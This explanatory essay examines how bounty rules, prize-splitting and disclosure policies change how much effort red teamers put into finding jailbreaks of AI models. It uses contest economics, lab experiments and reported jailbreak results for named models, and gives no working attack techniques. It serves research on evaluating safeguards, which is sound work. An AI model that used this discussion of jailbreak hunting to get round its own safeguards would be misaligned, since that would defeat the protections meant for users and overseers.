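# How publication and disclosure rules change the effort red teamers invest

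## Red teaming, bounties and disclosure rules

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures before others do. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) gives a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled environment and with the developer's collaboration. Red teamers often look for a jailbreak, an input that makes a model give answers its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most or all of a set of forbidden questions. It matters more than an ordinary jailbreak because an attacker can reuse it instead of starting again with every question.

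AI companies cite red teaming as evidence that a model is safe to release, and often the evidence is that the red teamers found nothing. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, ITPro quoted the company as saying that an external bug bounty, an offer to pay outsiders for finding flaws, had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". Outside red-teaming organisations had also failed to find one. A null result like this, where a search doesn't find the failure it looked for, could mean that the safeguards are strong or that the search was weak, and the number of hours spent testing isn't enough to tell which. The search might have been weak because the rewards were too small to hold anyone's attention, for example, or because the terms kept the best attackers away.

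Other accounts of the same model show that results depend heavily on who is searching and what counts as a finding. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, developed a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single-turn conversations within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days, according to the think tank CNAS (2026). Yet Quartz (2026) relayed Anthropic's statement that thousands of hours of testing by the US government, the same institute and third parties had found no universal jailbreak. Both can be true if the institute's jailbreak was not universal, and CyberScoop pointed out that Anthropic did not specify whether testers had found partial ones. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic also disputed an outside researcher's examples, saying that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the others contained only general information already in public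 sources. Some of those examples might have counted under a looser rule for valid findings.

### Bounties and contests

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report. The practice comes from software security, where outside researchers who look for flaws, often for a reward, are called bug hunters. Netscape coined the term "bug bounty program" in 1995 (Wachs, 2022, *Making Markets for Information Security*). Its programme had an initial budget of $50,000 and one condition, that Netscape would not make the rewarded flaws public. The company had already suffered bad publicity when researchers posted flaws in its browser to Bugtraq, an open mailing list. Google and Facebook did not follow until 2010 and 2011, and many smaller firms joined once platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd began to run bounties for them. Since bounties began, researchers have often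 wanted to publish their reports, while firms have tended to want them kept secret.

A capture-the-flag contest (CTF) is a timed security contest in which players score by solving set attack challenges. The organiser normally knows that each challenge has a solution, so when one goes unsolved, the organiser learns something about the players. Contests against commercial AI models also have time limits and prizes, but they target live products, in which nobody knows how many flaws remain. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a current contest that offers $300,000 in prize money for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies.

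### Four kinds of engagement

Red teamers work as salaried staff, contracted evaluators, bounty participants or unpaid volunteers. These categories follow a chart by the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), an organisation that studies algorithmic harm. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025) reproduces the chart.

Salaried red teamers do wide-ranging research and are paid whether or not they find anything, though a finding may help their standing in the company. They also tend to share a background. According to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, most employee red teamers have limited proficiency in linguistic, sociocultural, historical, legal or ethical matters. This probably narrows the range of failures they notice.

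Contracted evaluators provide a specific service for a limited time, and they too earn the same whatever they find. They could gain the next contract, but it is not obvious whether a client prefers a long list of flaws or a short one. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, includes people at such outsourcing firms, who saw their task as adversarial simulation aimed at technical risks. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found payments to people ranging from $38 for a brief session to $2,000 for ten hours of expert work.

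Bounty participants carry the risk of failure themselves. According to Wachs, the median flaw rated "critical" on HackerOne earned about $3,000 in 2021. Someone who searched for forty hours would earn $75 an hour if they found one such flaw, and nothing if they found no flaws. If a company reports a thousand hours of bounty hunting without a find, and the programme did not also pay for time, participants chose to work those hours expecting to be paid only if they succeeded.

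Volunteers work to learn, to build a public record of skill, or because they want safer systems. Paid bug hunters have similar motives. In a 2019 HackerOne survey, around 40% of respondents took part to learn and build a career, 14% for money and 13% for fun, though Wachs, who cites the survey, warns that the sample was not representative. A published report of a flaw in a well-known company's product can substitute for a formal degree, and Wachs thinks it may be worth most to people from developing countries. A ban on publication therefore reduces a bounty participant's total reward and may remove most of a volunteer's, while a salaried employee loses comparatively little.

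### The rules that can change effort

A company that invites attacks has to settle a number of terms, and each could alter how much searching it gets.

- Size and shape of the reward. OpenAI raised its top bounty to nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, as Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties*, reported; Anthropic has offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. A prize also needs a rule for dividing it. Under winner-takes-all, the first person to succeed gets everything. Under equal sharing, everyone who succeeds by the deadline gets the same share.
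- Payment for duplicates. Bounty programmes rarely pay for a flaw that someone else has already reported, even if it is still unfixed. Wachs describes a significant amount of wasted effort as the result.
- Publication rights. A confidentiality agreement forbids a red teamer to publish or share findings without permission. Coordinated disclosure means reporting privately first and publishing after a fix or an agreed deadline. Confidentiality agreements are common in private bounty programmes, and AJL notes that the organisations under test typically hold a right of non-disclosure.
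- Embargo length, meaning the wait between the report and the day the finder may publish. A wait of a month costs a job-seeker less than a wait of a year.
- Named or anonymous credit. A name turns a finding into a credential. Some people do without: one of the winners of Twitter's 2021 contest for reports of bias in its image-cropping algorithm stayed anonymous.
- Entry by application or open to all. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists Anthropic's model safety bounty as invite-only, for example, while Twitter's contest admitted anyone with a HackerOne account.
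- Sight of others' results. Participants may see every earlier report, a ranking of scores, or nothing. Twitter gave entrants its own internal analysis of the algorithm and asked for a substantial new contribution beyond it.

A disclosure rule is any rule on who may learn of a finding, when, and under whose name. This includes rules on publication rights, embargoes, credit and access to results. Legal exposure also matters. A safe harbour is a promise not to sue, report or ban people who test a system in good faith. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) reports that in conventional security testing, the host and the red team define scope, publication timelines and legal protection before work starts. It finds that AI red teaming has not yet shown the same commitment.

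### Who takes part, how long they search and where they look

"Effort" here means the number of people who take part, the hours each of them spends, and the part of the system they search, and a rule can change each of these separately. An invitation-only programme may have few participants who each work for weeks, while a large open prize may draw many who give up after an evening. Refusing to pay for duplicate reports could make bug hunters quit early, or it could push them away from the obvious places and into neglected ones, which would benefit the company.

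Direction is the easiest of the three to overlook, because a total of hours doesn't show where the effort went. Twitter's judges gave higher scores to harms that affected more users. AJL's researchers objected that such scoring discourages the search for biases against small groups, including trans people, and neither the prize money nor the one-week time limit would have corrected for that. Permission also affects where red teamers look. Feffer and colleagues asked major AI companies for permission to attack their models, received no reply, and were unwilling to break the terms of service. Partly for that reason, and partly because they lacked computing power, they ran their main experiments on five models with openly available weights. Many hours spent on one kind of harm may do little to uncover others. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes the chief aim of existing AI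 red teaming as a comprehensive view of a system's whole "harm surface".

In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) found that raising Google's bounties both redirected the attention of veteran researchers and attracted new ones.

### Capability estimates and safeguard estimates

Red teaming informs two estimates that readers easily confuse. A capability estimate is a judgement of what a model can do, based on tests. It depends on elicitation, which means getting the model to perform as well as it can on a task. A safeguard estimate is a judgement of how hard the model's protections are to get past, based on attacks.

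Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models show the difference between estimating a model's capabilities and estimating the strength of its safeguards, because they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms this for the latest pair. For the previous pair, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesise a known chemical or biological weapon. That is a capability estimate, and it would hold even if nobody ever jailbroke Fable. The same document also reports that Anthropic had "not found evidence of a critical severity jailbreak" for Fable 5.1, which is evidence about the safeguards. Too little effort makes both kinds of estimate too reassuring, because poor elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is and half-hearted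 attacks make its safeguards look stronger than they are.

"Critical" is also the top band on a draft severity scale that Anthropic published when it redeployed Fable 5. The scale adds up four scores: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into a working attack, and how easily an attacker can obtain it. A technique that is already public gets the maximum score for the last of these, while one that requires months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero. This is reasonable for measuring present danger but less well suited to measuring how well the safeguards hold, because the same jailbreak can score lower if its finder agreed to keep it confidential.

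### Effort times yield

The count of findings from any search depends on two factors:

expected findings = effort × findings per unit of effort

Effort is the number of people multiplied by the average hours each spends. Yield is the number of findings per unit of effort, averaged over the whole search, and it usually falls as the search goes on because people find the easy flaws first. By definition, the number of findings equals effort multiplied by yield, so neither effort nor yield can be worked out from a count of findings alone.

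Two hypothetical programmes, Alder and Birch, each report four valid jailbreaks. Alder's 10 red teamers worked 20 hours each, or 200 hours in all, and found one jailbreak every 50 hours on average. Birch's 100 red teamers also worked 20 hours each, or 2,000 hours in all, and found one every 500 hours. Anyone who saw only the two reports would rank the systems equally. At the same yields, another 200 hours would be expected to produce four more jailbreaks at Alder and 0.4 at Birch. If Birch's owner had paid for only 200 hours, its red teamers would probably have found nothing at that yield, and the company could truthfully have said so.

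Publishing the hours helps, but yield still depends on both the weakness of the system and the skill of the people attacking it. If Alder hired specialists who find flaws ten times as fast as Birch's crowd on any target, the two systems are equally weak. Differences in skill that large are plausible. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours in April 2026. The institute plainly achieves more in an hour than the average attacker. The attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve their goal, has the same problem because it is a yield per attempt, so it rises with better attackers as well as with worse safeguards.

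One remedy is to have the same team test every model in the same way. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI tested four models under identical conditions and reported the cost to an attacker. It found no universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000, but broke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each. Those successes show that the team's methods can break some models, which makes the null result for the two stronger models more informative, though it still reflects only one team's methods.

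Because of this identity, the response of findings to a change in pay doesn't by itself show whether effort or yield changed. Economists measure that response as an elasticity, which here is the percentage change in findings divided by the percentage change in reward. For small changes, the percentage change in findings is roughly the percentage change in effort plus the percentage change in yield. If a 10% rise in bounties brings 5% more findings, the elasticity is 0.5 whether people searched the same places for 5% longer or spent the same hours in places that yielded 5% more findings per hour.

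## What economic theory predicts about effort

Economic models of search begin with one person deciding whether to carry on. A red teamer who has found nothing so far does not know if there is anything to find. Another week of work pays only if a jailbreak exists, the red teamer finds it that week, and the company then rewards them for it. Someone who cares only about money should therefore continue as long as

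belief that a flaw exists × chance of finding it this week if it does × expected reward > cost of the week

where the cost includes whatever else they could have earned in the time. Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske (2024), in *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch*, use almost the same condition for a bug bounty, although their bug hunters decide only once whether to search.

Each failed search lowers a red teamer's belief that a jailbreak exists, and so lowers the expected reward from searching again. Suppose that Ines, a red teamer with no rivals, can earn $10,000 for a jailbreak. She thinks there is a 50% chance that one exists, and if it does, she has a 50% chance of finding it in any week. A week of her time costs $900. Her first week is worth 0.5 × 0.5 × $10,000 = $2,500. If she finds nothing, her belief falls to 33% by Bayes' rule, because a failed week is twice as likely if there is no jailbreak.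 A second week is then worth $1,667. After two failures, her belief is 20% and a third week is worth $1,000, so she continues. After three, her belief is 11% and a fourth week is worth $556, so she stops. Her threshold is a belief of 18%, which is the weekly cost divided by the product of the weekly chance of success and the reward.

The example holds her weekly chance fixed, but in real bounty programmes it tends to fall, according to *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016). The stopping rule matters most for people who choose their own hours. Feffer and colleagues found that exercises with human red teamers allowed anything from 30 minutes to two weeks. In a half-hour session, the organiser has mostly decided in advance when the red teamers stop.

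### Duplicates, embargoes and lost credit

Many disclosure rules reduce the expected reward. Ines's third week is worth only $100 more than it costs her, so any cut of more than 10% makes her stop a week sooner. If the programme doesn't pay for duplicates, a 15% chance that someone else has already reported the jailbreak is enough to make her stop, because it lowers the value of the week to $850. Rivals reduce the expected reward most when they are looking for the same thing. In the bounty model of *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), each hacker's effort falls as more competitors search for the same type of flaw.

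Suppose that only $6,000 of the $10,000 is cash, and that the other $4,000 is what a published finding under her own name would do for Ines's career. An embargo that halves the career value makes her third week worth $800. A confidentiality agreement removes the career value and makes that week worth $600. She stops after two weeks under either rule. But a red teamer whose week cost $1,200 would search for two weeks with or without the embargo, and for only one under the confidentiality agreement. How much more effort a company loses by choosing the stricter rule therefore depends on what the red teamer's time costs.

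According to *Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026), delaying a lone searcher's reward by a time Δ multiplies the belief they need in order to search by e^(rΔ), where r is the rate at which they discount the future. If Ines had to wait a year for the whole $10,000 and discounted it at 20% a year, her threshold would rise from 18% to about 22%, and she would stop after two failed weeks instead of three.

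Delay can also interrupt investment when there are rivals. In the main version of their model, a stream of investors tries for the same innovation, each attempt takes a fixed time to produce a result, and only the first success pays. Each investor therefore risks losing to an earlier attempt that is still pending. If the lag is long enough, investment stops for a while and then resumes as that risk fades. A bounty programme that keeps reports secret for months might see similar lulls, but the model fits red teaming only loosely, because a red teamer usually knows at once whether their own attack worked.

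### A contest in which success may be impossible

When several red teamers search for the same jailbreak, each one's belief about whether it exists depends partly on what they hear about the others. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) ask how an organiser who wants one success should divide a fixed prize, and what it should tell contestants, when nobody knows whether success is possible.

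Their introductory example has two contestants and two periods. Neither contestant sees how hard the other works, but the organiser sees every success. Results are public if the organiser announces successes at the end of the first period, and hidden if it announces nothing until the contest ends. "Hidden" refers only to whether anyone has succeeded, not to whether the finder may later publish the method.

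Ines now has a rival, Paul, with the same costs, chances and beliefs, and they compete for the same $10,000 over two weeks. If both succeed in the same week, they split the prize. If a jailbreak exists and both are searching, a success pays $5,000 or $10,000 with equal probability, or $7,500 on average, as long as nobody succeeded earlier or can claim a share later. The first week of a winner-takes-all contest is therefore worth 0.5 × 0.5 × $7,500 = $1,875 to each of them, so both search. What happens after a failed first week depends on the rule.

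With public results and winner-takes-all, a success in the first week ends the contest. If there is none, Ines and Paul each know of two failures, their own and their rival's, and their belief drops from 50% to 20%. Both will search for a second week only if

belief after two failures × weekly chance × expected prize ≥ cost

The left side is 0.2 × 0.5 × $7,500 = $750, which is less than the $900 weekly cost, so both stop. The example ignores the possibility that one of them would continue if sure that the other had quit, because an unshared prize makes the week worth $1,000. At any weekly cost between $1,000 and $1,042, each would stop whatever the other did, and the comparison with the other rules would be the same.

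Equal sharing doesn't help while results are public. If both contestants have failed, the second week is still worth $750. The rule changes behaviour only when someone has succeeded. If Paul hears that Ines has found a jailbreak, he knows that one exists and that he can still earn half the prize. His second week is then worth 0.5 × $5,000 = $2,500, so he searches. The company already has the one success it wanted, so it gains nothing from his work. Sharing can also reduce effort in the first week, since an early finder will probably have to split the prize, and each contestant may prefer to wait and see whether the other finds anything.

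Hiding results under winner-takes-all makes matters worse. Paul fails in the first week and hears nothing about Ines. From his own failure he puts the chance that a jailbreak exists at one in three, and if it does, Ines had an even chance of finding it. There is therefore a one-in-six chance that she has already taken the prize. His condition is

chance that the other failed × belief after two failures × weekly chance × expected prize ≥ cost

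and the left side is 5/6 × $750 = $625.

Finally, suppose that the company hides results and shares the prize equally. Paul now has something to gain even if Ines succeeded in the first week, and his condition becomes

(chance that the other succeeded × weekly chance × half the prize) + (chance that the other failed × belief after two failures × weekly chance × expected prize) ≥ cost

The new part is 1/6 × 0.5 × $5,000, or about $417. With the earlier $625, the second week is worth about $1,042, so both of them continue.

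Hiding results helps only if the prize is shared. Suppose Paul and Ines are both searching for a jailbreak that may not exist. If Ines succeeded, that would prove there is one to find. Under winner-takes-all, this would give Paul no reason to search, because the prize would be gone. If the prize is shared, the possibility that she has succeeded gives him a reason to search. Since he can't tell whether she has, he also searches when she has failed, which is when the company needs him. A public announcement of her failure would remove that reason.

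Suppose that each contest ends without a jailbreak. Under public winner-takes-all, Ines and Paul have spent two weeks searching between them, which leaves a 20% chance that a jailbreak exists. Under hidden equal sharing they have spent four, which leaves about a 6% chance. If a jailbreak existed, they would have found it 75% of the time in the public contest and 94% of the time in the hidden one. Yet both companies could advertise the same prize, number of contestants and null result.

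### Larger contests

In the full model, any number of contestants can adjust their effort continuously. In the best public winner-takes-all contest, everyone searches until their shared belief falls to the cost divided by the success rate times the prize, the same threshold Ines used when searching alone. Halac and colleagues show that the number of contestants then has no effect on the chance of success. A bigger group searches faster, but it also accumulates failures faster, so the group quits after the same total effort.

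With two contestants, hidden equal sharing does better whenever a contestant who knew that the other had succeeded would still find it worth searching for half the prize. Ines and Paul would, because searching for half the prize brings an expected $2,500 a week and costs $900. In larger groups, an intermediate rule can be best, in which the organiser keeps quiet until a certain number of people have succeeded, then announces it, and everyone stops. The right number is the largest at which an equal share of the prize still justifies the cost of searching. At a success rate of 0.5 a week, a $10,000 prize and a $900 weekly cost, it is five. Halac and colleagues prove that this design is the best among contests in which an early success never earns less than a later one. Columbia Business School's *How to Design a Winning Innovation Contest* (2014) describes a simpler variant from Halac, which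 begins with public winner-takes-all and switches to hidden equal sharing at a set time. The less likely success is, the earlier the switch should come.

Hidden equal sharing can beat public winner-takes-all even when contestants are almost sure that success is possible. In one example they start out 95% sure, and hidden equal sharing does better with any number of contestants from two to thirteen. The chance of success is highest with three. But if contestants are certain that success is possible, they learn nothing about feasibility from failures, and no rule beats public winner-takes-all. Contestants have that certainty in most capture-the-flag contests, but not when they compete for a bounty on a universal jailbreak of a well-defended model.

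A contestant who has succeeded has reason to keep the result hidden. If Ines told Paul about her jailbreak, the value of his second week would rise from $1,042 to $2,500, so the news would encourage him to compete for a share rather than scare him off. A contestant who has failed has more reason to talk, since bad news could persuade a rival to quit, but failure is hard to prove. Friendly conversation is a more likely threat to secrecy. If red teamers honestly compare notes on what hasn't worked, they restore the pessimism that the company was trying to avoid.

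A company can also directly influence the belief that there is a flaw to find, by planting one. Gersbach and colleagues show that one artificial bug with its own prize achieves all the gains this method can offer, and that it helps most when the company places a high value on real bugs or has a small budget. After three failed weeks on her own, Ines values a fourth at $556. If the company has planted a jailbreak with a $1,000 prize, and she has a 50% chance of finding it that week, the week is worth $1,056 and she continues. The weakness of Gersbach and colleagues' model is that people decide only once whether to take part, so finding the planted flaw doesn't interrupt the search for real ones. A real red teamer might look only for the kind of flaw a company would plant, and stop after finding it.

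### How well the assumptions fit red teaming

Economists have since tested the contest model in the laboratory, but its assumptions also need checking against what red teamers do. Halac and colleagues assume that the organiser values only one success. This suits a company that wants to know whether any universal jailbreak exists. A company that wants to repair its safeguards has reason to pay for several different jailbreaks, so Paul's search after Ines has succeeded is no longer wasted. If the organiser wants a success from every contestant, public equal sharing is sometimes the best rule.

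Success may also come in stages. A red teamer might first get past the safeguards on a few questions and later develop a strategy that works on nearly all of them. In *Designing Dynamic Contests*, Bimpikis, Ehsani and Mostagir model two competitors who must complete two stages, the first of which may be impossible. A competitor who learns that a rival has completed the first stage is encouraged that it can be done but discouraged to be behind. Among contests with the same expected budget and a final prize large enough to keep the trailing competitor in the race, they find that hiding partial progress makes it more likely that someone eventually finishes, while announcing it immediately makes the contest finish sooner, if it finishes at all.

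A contest organiser can do better than either immediate disclosure or complete silence by keeping quiet for a set period, then announcing any partial progress and paying an intermediate award to whoever completed the first stage in time. In the theoretical comparison, this design always beats immediate disclosure if the period is well chosen. It also beats complete silence when the second stage takes much longer than the first and the competitors were doubtful enough at the start. A bounty for universal jailbreaks could copy the design by paying for partial ones and announcing them on a fixed date.

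Ines and Paul are identical, but red teamers differ a lot in skill and in what their time is worth. Halac and colleagues expect people with higher costs to give up sooner. The effect of skill is harder to predict, because a skilled searcher gets more from each week but also becomes pessimistic faster after a failed one. Chen and Liu (2024) study a leader and a chaser in *Chasing Contests* and find that the chaser always searches at least as long when results are hidden as when they are public. This suggests that hiding results can keep weaker contestants in the search, though they won't necessarily find more.

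Differences in cost also affect how many people a company should invite. In *Crowdsearch*, Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023) model potential searchers who each have a private cost and decide once whether to take part. A larger crowd lowers everyone's chance of winning, so fewer of those invited choose to search, and inviting more people can even reduce the chance that anyone finds the flaw. They also conclude that a single prize maximises the chance of finding it. This result differs from the case for equal sharing because their searchers never see a failure and so never become discouraged. Which result applies to a bounty depends on whether people mostly decide at the outset whether to search, as they might for an evening's contest, or reconsider as they go.

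The least realistic assumption for AI red teaming is probably that contestants learn nothing about technique from each other. In these models, a rival's success shows that a flaw exists but gives no help in finding it. A published jailbreak shows both that a flaw exists and how to find it. It may raise everyone's weekly chance of finding a related one, a benefit of disclosure that the models leave out. It could also tempt red teamers to wait for someone else's method and adapt it. Halac and colleagues do consider contestants who can't prove a success without handing over the innovation itself. In a hidden contest, such contestants would tell rivals nothing. If that holds for jailbreaks, competition for a prize will suppress the exchange of methods even where no confidentiality agreement forbids it.

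Halac and colleagues note that a prize can also consist of publicity, which the organiser allocates among those who succeed. Publicity may not divide the way money does. If a company names both Ines and Paul as finders, each could get more than half the career benefit of being named alone, so equal sharing would discourage them less than the cash example implies. But if employers care only about who was first, equal sharing would discourage them just as much or more.

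According to *Crowdsearch*, even an unlimited crowd can't guarantee a find unless it includes people who would search without a reward, such as those who enjoy it. Organisers of red-teaming exercises seem to value such people, since Feffer and colleagues found instructions that appealed to participants' wish to make AI safer.

A financial stake in a model's release can also reduce effort. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) recommends that contracted red teamers hold no equity in the developer and have no substantial gain from the model's deployment, because either would give them a reason to do worse. In the stopping rule, such a stake lowers the reward for finding an attack. If a successful attack would delay a release and cost Ines $2,000 on her shares, her $10,000 bounty is worth only $8,000 to her, and she stops after two weeks instead of three. The same reasoning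 applies to salaried red teamers who own stock in their employer.

### Contests for the best result

Some contests award the prize to the best submission instead of the first success. In *Search Contests*, Ozdenoren and Erkurt (2026) assume that contestants pay for each attempt, see only their own results, and submit one when they are satisfied. If attempts are unlimited, each contestant stops at the first result in the top Nc/W of the distribution, where N is the number of contestants, c the cost of an attempt and W the prize. Adding contestants therefore leads each one to accept a weaker result and does not increase total effort. With a $10,000 prize and attempts that cost $100, five contestants each wait for a result in the top 5%, which takes 20 attempts on average. Ten contestants each accept a result in the top 10%, which takes 10 attempts on average. In both cases, the contestants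 together make an average of 100 attempts and spend $10,000, the full value of the prize.

A cap on attempts can reverse the discouraging effect of extra rivals. If each attempt also requires few resources, adding a rival makes each contestant hold out for a better result, although in a large enough field it reduces effort again. Ozdenoren and Erkurt point out that the economist Curtis Taylor missed this possibility in an influential 1995 paper. They also find that prizes affect effort only through their average and the amount for last place, so how the organiser splits the money among the top ranks makes no difference.

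Making results public can be the best policy in contests of this kind. Chen, Chen and Knyazev (2022), in *Information disclosure in dynamic research contests*, study a winner-takes-all prize for the best submission. If the contest has no end date and the sponsor chooses the prize well, revealing every submission immediately leads to exactly the research the sponsor would order if it could direct the contestants. The working paper, Chen, Knyazev and Chen (2019), had limited the claim to "a natural set of disclosure policies".

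This is compatible with the case for hiding results. Chen and colleagues build on Taylor's model, in which contestants draw their results from a known distribution. A rival's failure is therefore no evidence that success is impossible, so hiding it doesn't improve morale, while showing the best submission lets everyone see what they have to beat. An open-ended bounty that grades jailbreaks by severity resembles Taylor's contest when everyone expects the model to have some jailbreaks. A short contest to find out whether a universal jailbreak exists is closer to the problem that Ines and Paul face.

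### Bounties that compete with attackers

Some people who find a flaw could use it or sell it. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, published in *Management Science*, models a company and a population of hackers all looking for the same flaw. Each participant's chance of finding it first is their own effort divided by the sum of everyone's effort and a constant for the difficulty of the search. The hackers differ in how much they could gain from misusing the flaw.

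Suppose a company offers a $10,000 bounty for a flaw that three hackers could exploit for $500, $5,000 and $50,000. The $500 hacker might not have searched before, but now searches and reports. The $5,000 hacker would have attacked but now reports instead, a shift known as attack diversion. The $50,000 hacker still attacks, but faces more competition from the other two and less from the company, which searches less because others are searching too. If the bounty attracts few new searchers, the company's reduced search can outweigh the added competition, and the remaining attackers work harder than before the bounty. Security still improves overall in the model, because fewer people are trying to misuse the flaw and more are trying to report it.

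The company has to offer the same bounty to everyone, including people who would never have attacked, which discourages it from offering enough to win over the more dangerous hackers. The article cites Uber, which once paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, although the top reward on its public programme at the time was $10,000. A bounty therefore draws reports only from people who expect to gain more from reporting a flaw than from attacking. If nobody reports a flaw, that is only weak evidence that the system is safe from attackers with more to gain, although the size of the unclaimed bounty is some measure of security.

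In this model, two popular reforms, safe harbours and penalties for duplicate reports, can leave the company worse off. A safe harbour encourages honest testing, but it may also reduce the legal risk for attackers, who look much like honest testers until they misuse what they find. It raises the company's payoff if attackers remain almost as exposed to prosecution as before. Otherwise it helps only a company that is poor at finding its own flaws. One remedy is to protect only testers who identify themselves, as Amazon does by asking participants to include their account details in test traffic. Penalties for duplicate reports presumably do harm because they discourage useful searching as well as duplicates. Handling duplicates more efficiently, for example with software that recognises them, avoids this problem and benefits the company if the software is cheap enough.

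## Controlled experiments on disclosure rules

There are theoretical reasons both for sharing results among contestants and for hiding them. Experiments help show which matter more, because the organiser can change the disclosure rule while keeping the problem and the type of participant the same.

### Sharing solutions during a contest

*"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse* (Boudreau and Lakhani, 2015) describes an experiment on TopCoder, a platform where programmers compete to solve set problems. The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries, and 44% were professionals. Harvard Medical School supplied the problem, and participants had two weeks to write an algorithm that annotated genetic sequences quickly and accurately. An automated test scored each submission, and participants could submit as often as they liked.

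The researchers ranked participants by skill and, within each successive trio, randomly assigned one person to each of three groups. In the end-only group, participants could not see each other's code until the contest ended. In the continuous group, they could read every submission as soon as it arrived. The mixed group kept code private for the first week and shared all of it in the second. Participants in every group could see each other's scores throughout.

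| | End-only | Mixed | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted anything | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Self-reported hours per participant | 14.1 | not reported | 10.0 |
| Distinct approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The continuous-sharing group put in much less effort than the end-only group. It had 28% fewer participants, and they reported working 29% fewer hours on average. If the 60% who answered the question about hours were typical, the group worked about 330 hours in total, compared with about 650 in the end-only group. It also made 69% fewer submissions, but this probably overstates the difference in effort. Participants who could study other people's code and scores had less need to test their own code, and some may have held back submissions to avoid helping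 their rivals.

The best score nevertheless rose from 71 to 100. Of the 33 participants in the continuous group, 30 read other people's code, looking at an average of 34 submissions each, and most of the group improved together. The gains were concentrated among the stronger entries. The cutoff for the top tenth rose from 47 to 94, while the median barely moved.

The continuous group also tried 30% fewer approaches. Three specialists identified the approaches by checking which of ten techniques each submission combined. Part of this drop is because the group made fewer submissions, but each participant also tried 15% fewer approaches, and the group concentrated on a few that worked well. Concentrating this way is efficient if the organiser wants one excellent algorithm. A company that wants to know how many ways there are past its safeguards might prefer the wider search, even though much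 of it would produce nothing useful.

The mixed group had 93% as many participants and 74% as many submissions as the end-only group, and its best score was 83. Its participants worked privately first and shared later, much as in coordinated disclosure. This suggests that a short delay before publication might preserve most of the effort while letting people learn from each other.

The experiment had 733 participants but ran each disclosure regime only once, which weakens the evidence for these findings. People in the continuous group influenced each other, so one strong early submission could have raised the whole group's scores. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against expecting open sharing to produce better solutions in general and put more weight on the trade-off between effort and reuse.

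Pay also differed between the groups. In the continuous group, half the prize money went to people whose code the winners said they had used, which cut the weekly first prize from $500 to $250. Some of the drop in effort may therefore be a response to smaller prizes for winning. The end-only group's code was due to become public eventually, so the experiment compares early with late publication and doesn't test the effect of keeping code secret permanently.

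### News that a rival has failed

In *Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation*, Deck and Kimbrough (2017) tested the two-period contest model of Halac and colleagues on 56 people, mostly undergraduates, in Alaska. Participants attempted to innovate by drawing a poker chip from a bag of 20, and a green chip was a success. The bag had an 80% chance of containing any green chips. The prize was $40, and anyone who declined a draw received $6, so each draw in effect cost $6.

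Each participant made choices under all four combinations of public or hidden results and winner-takes-all or equal sharing, and for several different chances of drawing a green chip from a good bag. The main question was whether they would pay for a second draw after failing on the first.

Deck and Kimbrough plot the answers but don't print the percentages. The rates below are calculated from their regression estimates and are accurate to within about three percentage points. For the public contests, the rates cover only people who learned that their rival had failed too. The word in brackets is the model's prediction for someone who cares only about average earnings.

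| Rule | 25% chance per draw | 50% chance per draw | 75% chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden, equal sharing | 51% (stop) | 87% (search) | 87% (search) |
| Hidden, winner-takes-all | 47% (stop) | 72% (stop) | 70% (stop) |
| Public, equal sharing | 52% (search) | 74% (search) | 38% (stop) |
| Public, winner-takes-all | 47% (search) | 79% (search) | 28% (stop) |

Hidden equal sharing never did noticeably worse than the alternatives, and at a 75% chance per draw it did far better than either public contest. If two people both drew in the first period, behaved as these rates suggest afterwards, and never found a green chip, the chance that the bag had contained one would be about 14% under public winner-takes-all and about 3% under hidden equal sharing.

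At a 25% chance of success per draw, the rule made almost no difference. After a failure, a second draw cost $6 and was worth $6.06 in a public contest and $5.86 under hidden equal sharing. The model therefore predicts a second draw only in the public contest, but the expected gain or loss was at most 14 cents, so it is unsurprising that about half the subjects searched in each case.

Subjects departed most from theory in the hidden winner-takes-all contest. When each draw from a bag with green chips had a 75% chance of success, a second attempt was worth only $2.34, because the rival might already have won and the bag might contain no green chips. Yet about 70% of subjects gave up $6 to make it. They may have taken account of their own failure but not thought much about the rival. Someone reasoning that way would see a 50% chance that the bag contained green chips and value the draw at 0.5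 × 0.75 × $40 = $15. If red teamers also think little about rivals they can't see, hiding results could prolong the search even in a winner-takes-all bounty, where theory predicts the opposite.

Deck and Kimbrough conclude that hiding results works better under either prize rule. Under winner-takes-all, that conclusion depends on the 75% condition, because in the 50% condition slightly more people continued when results were public.

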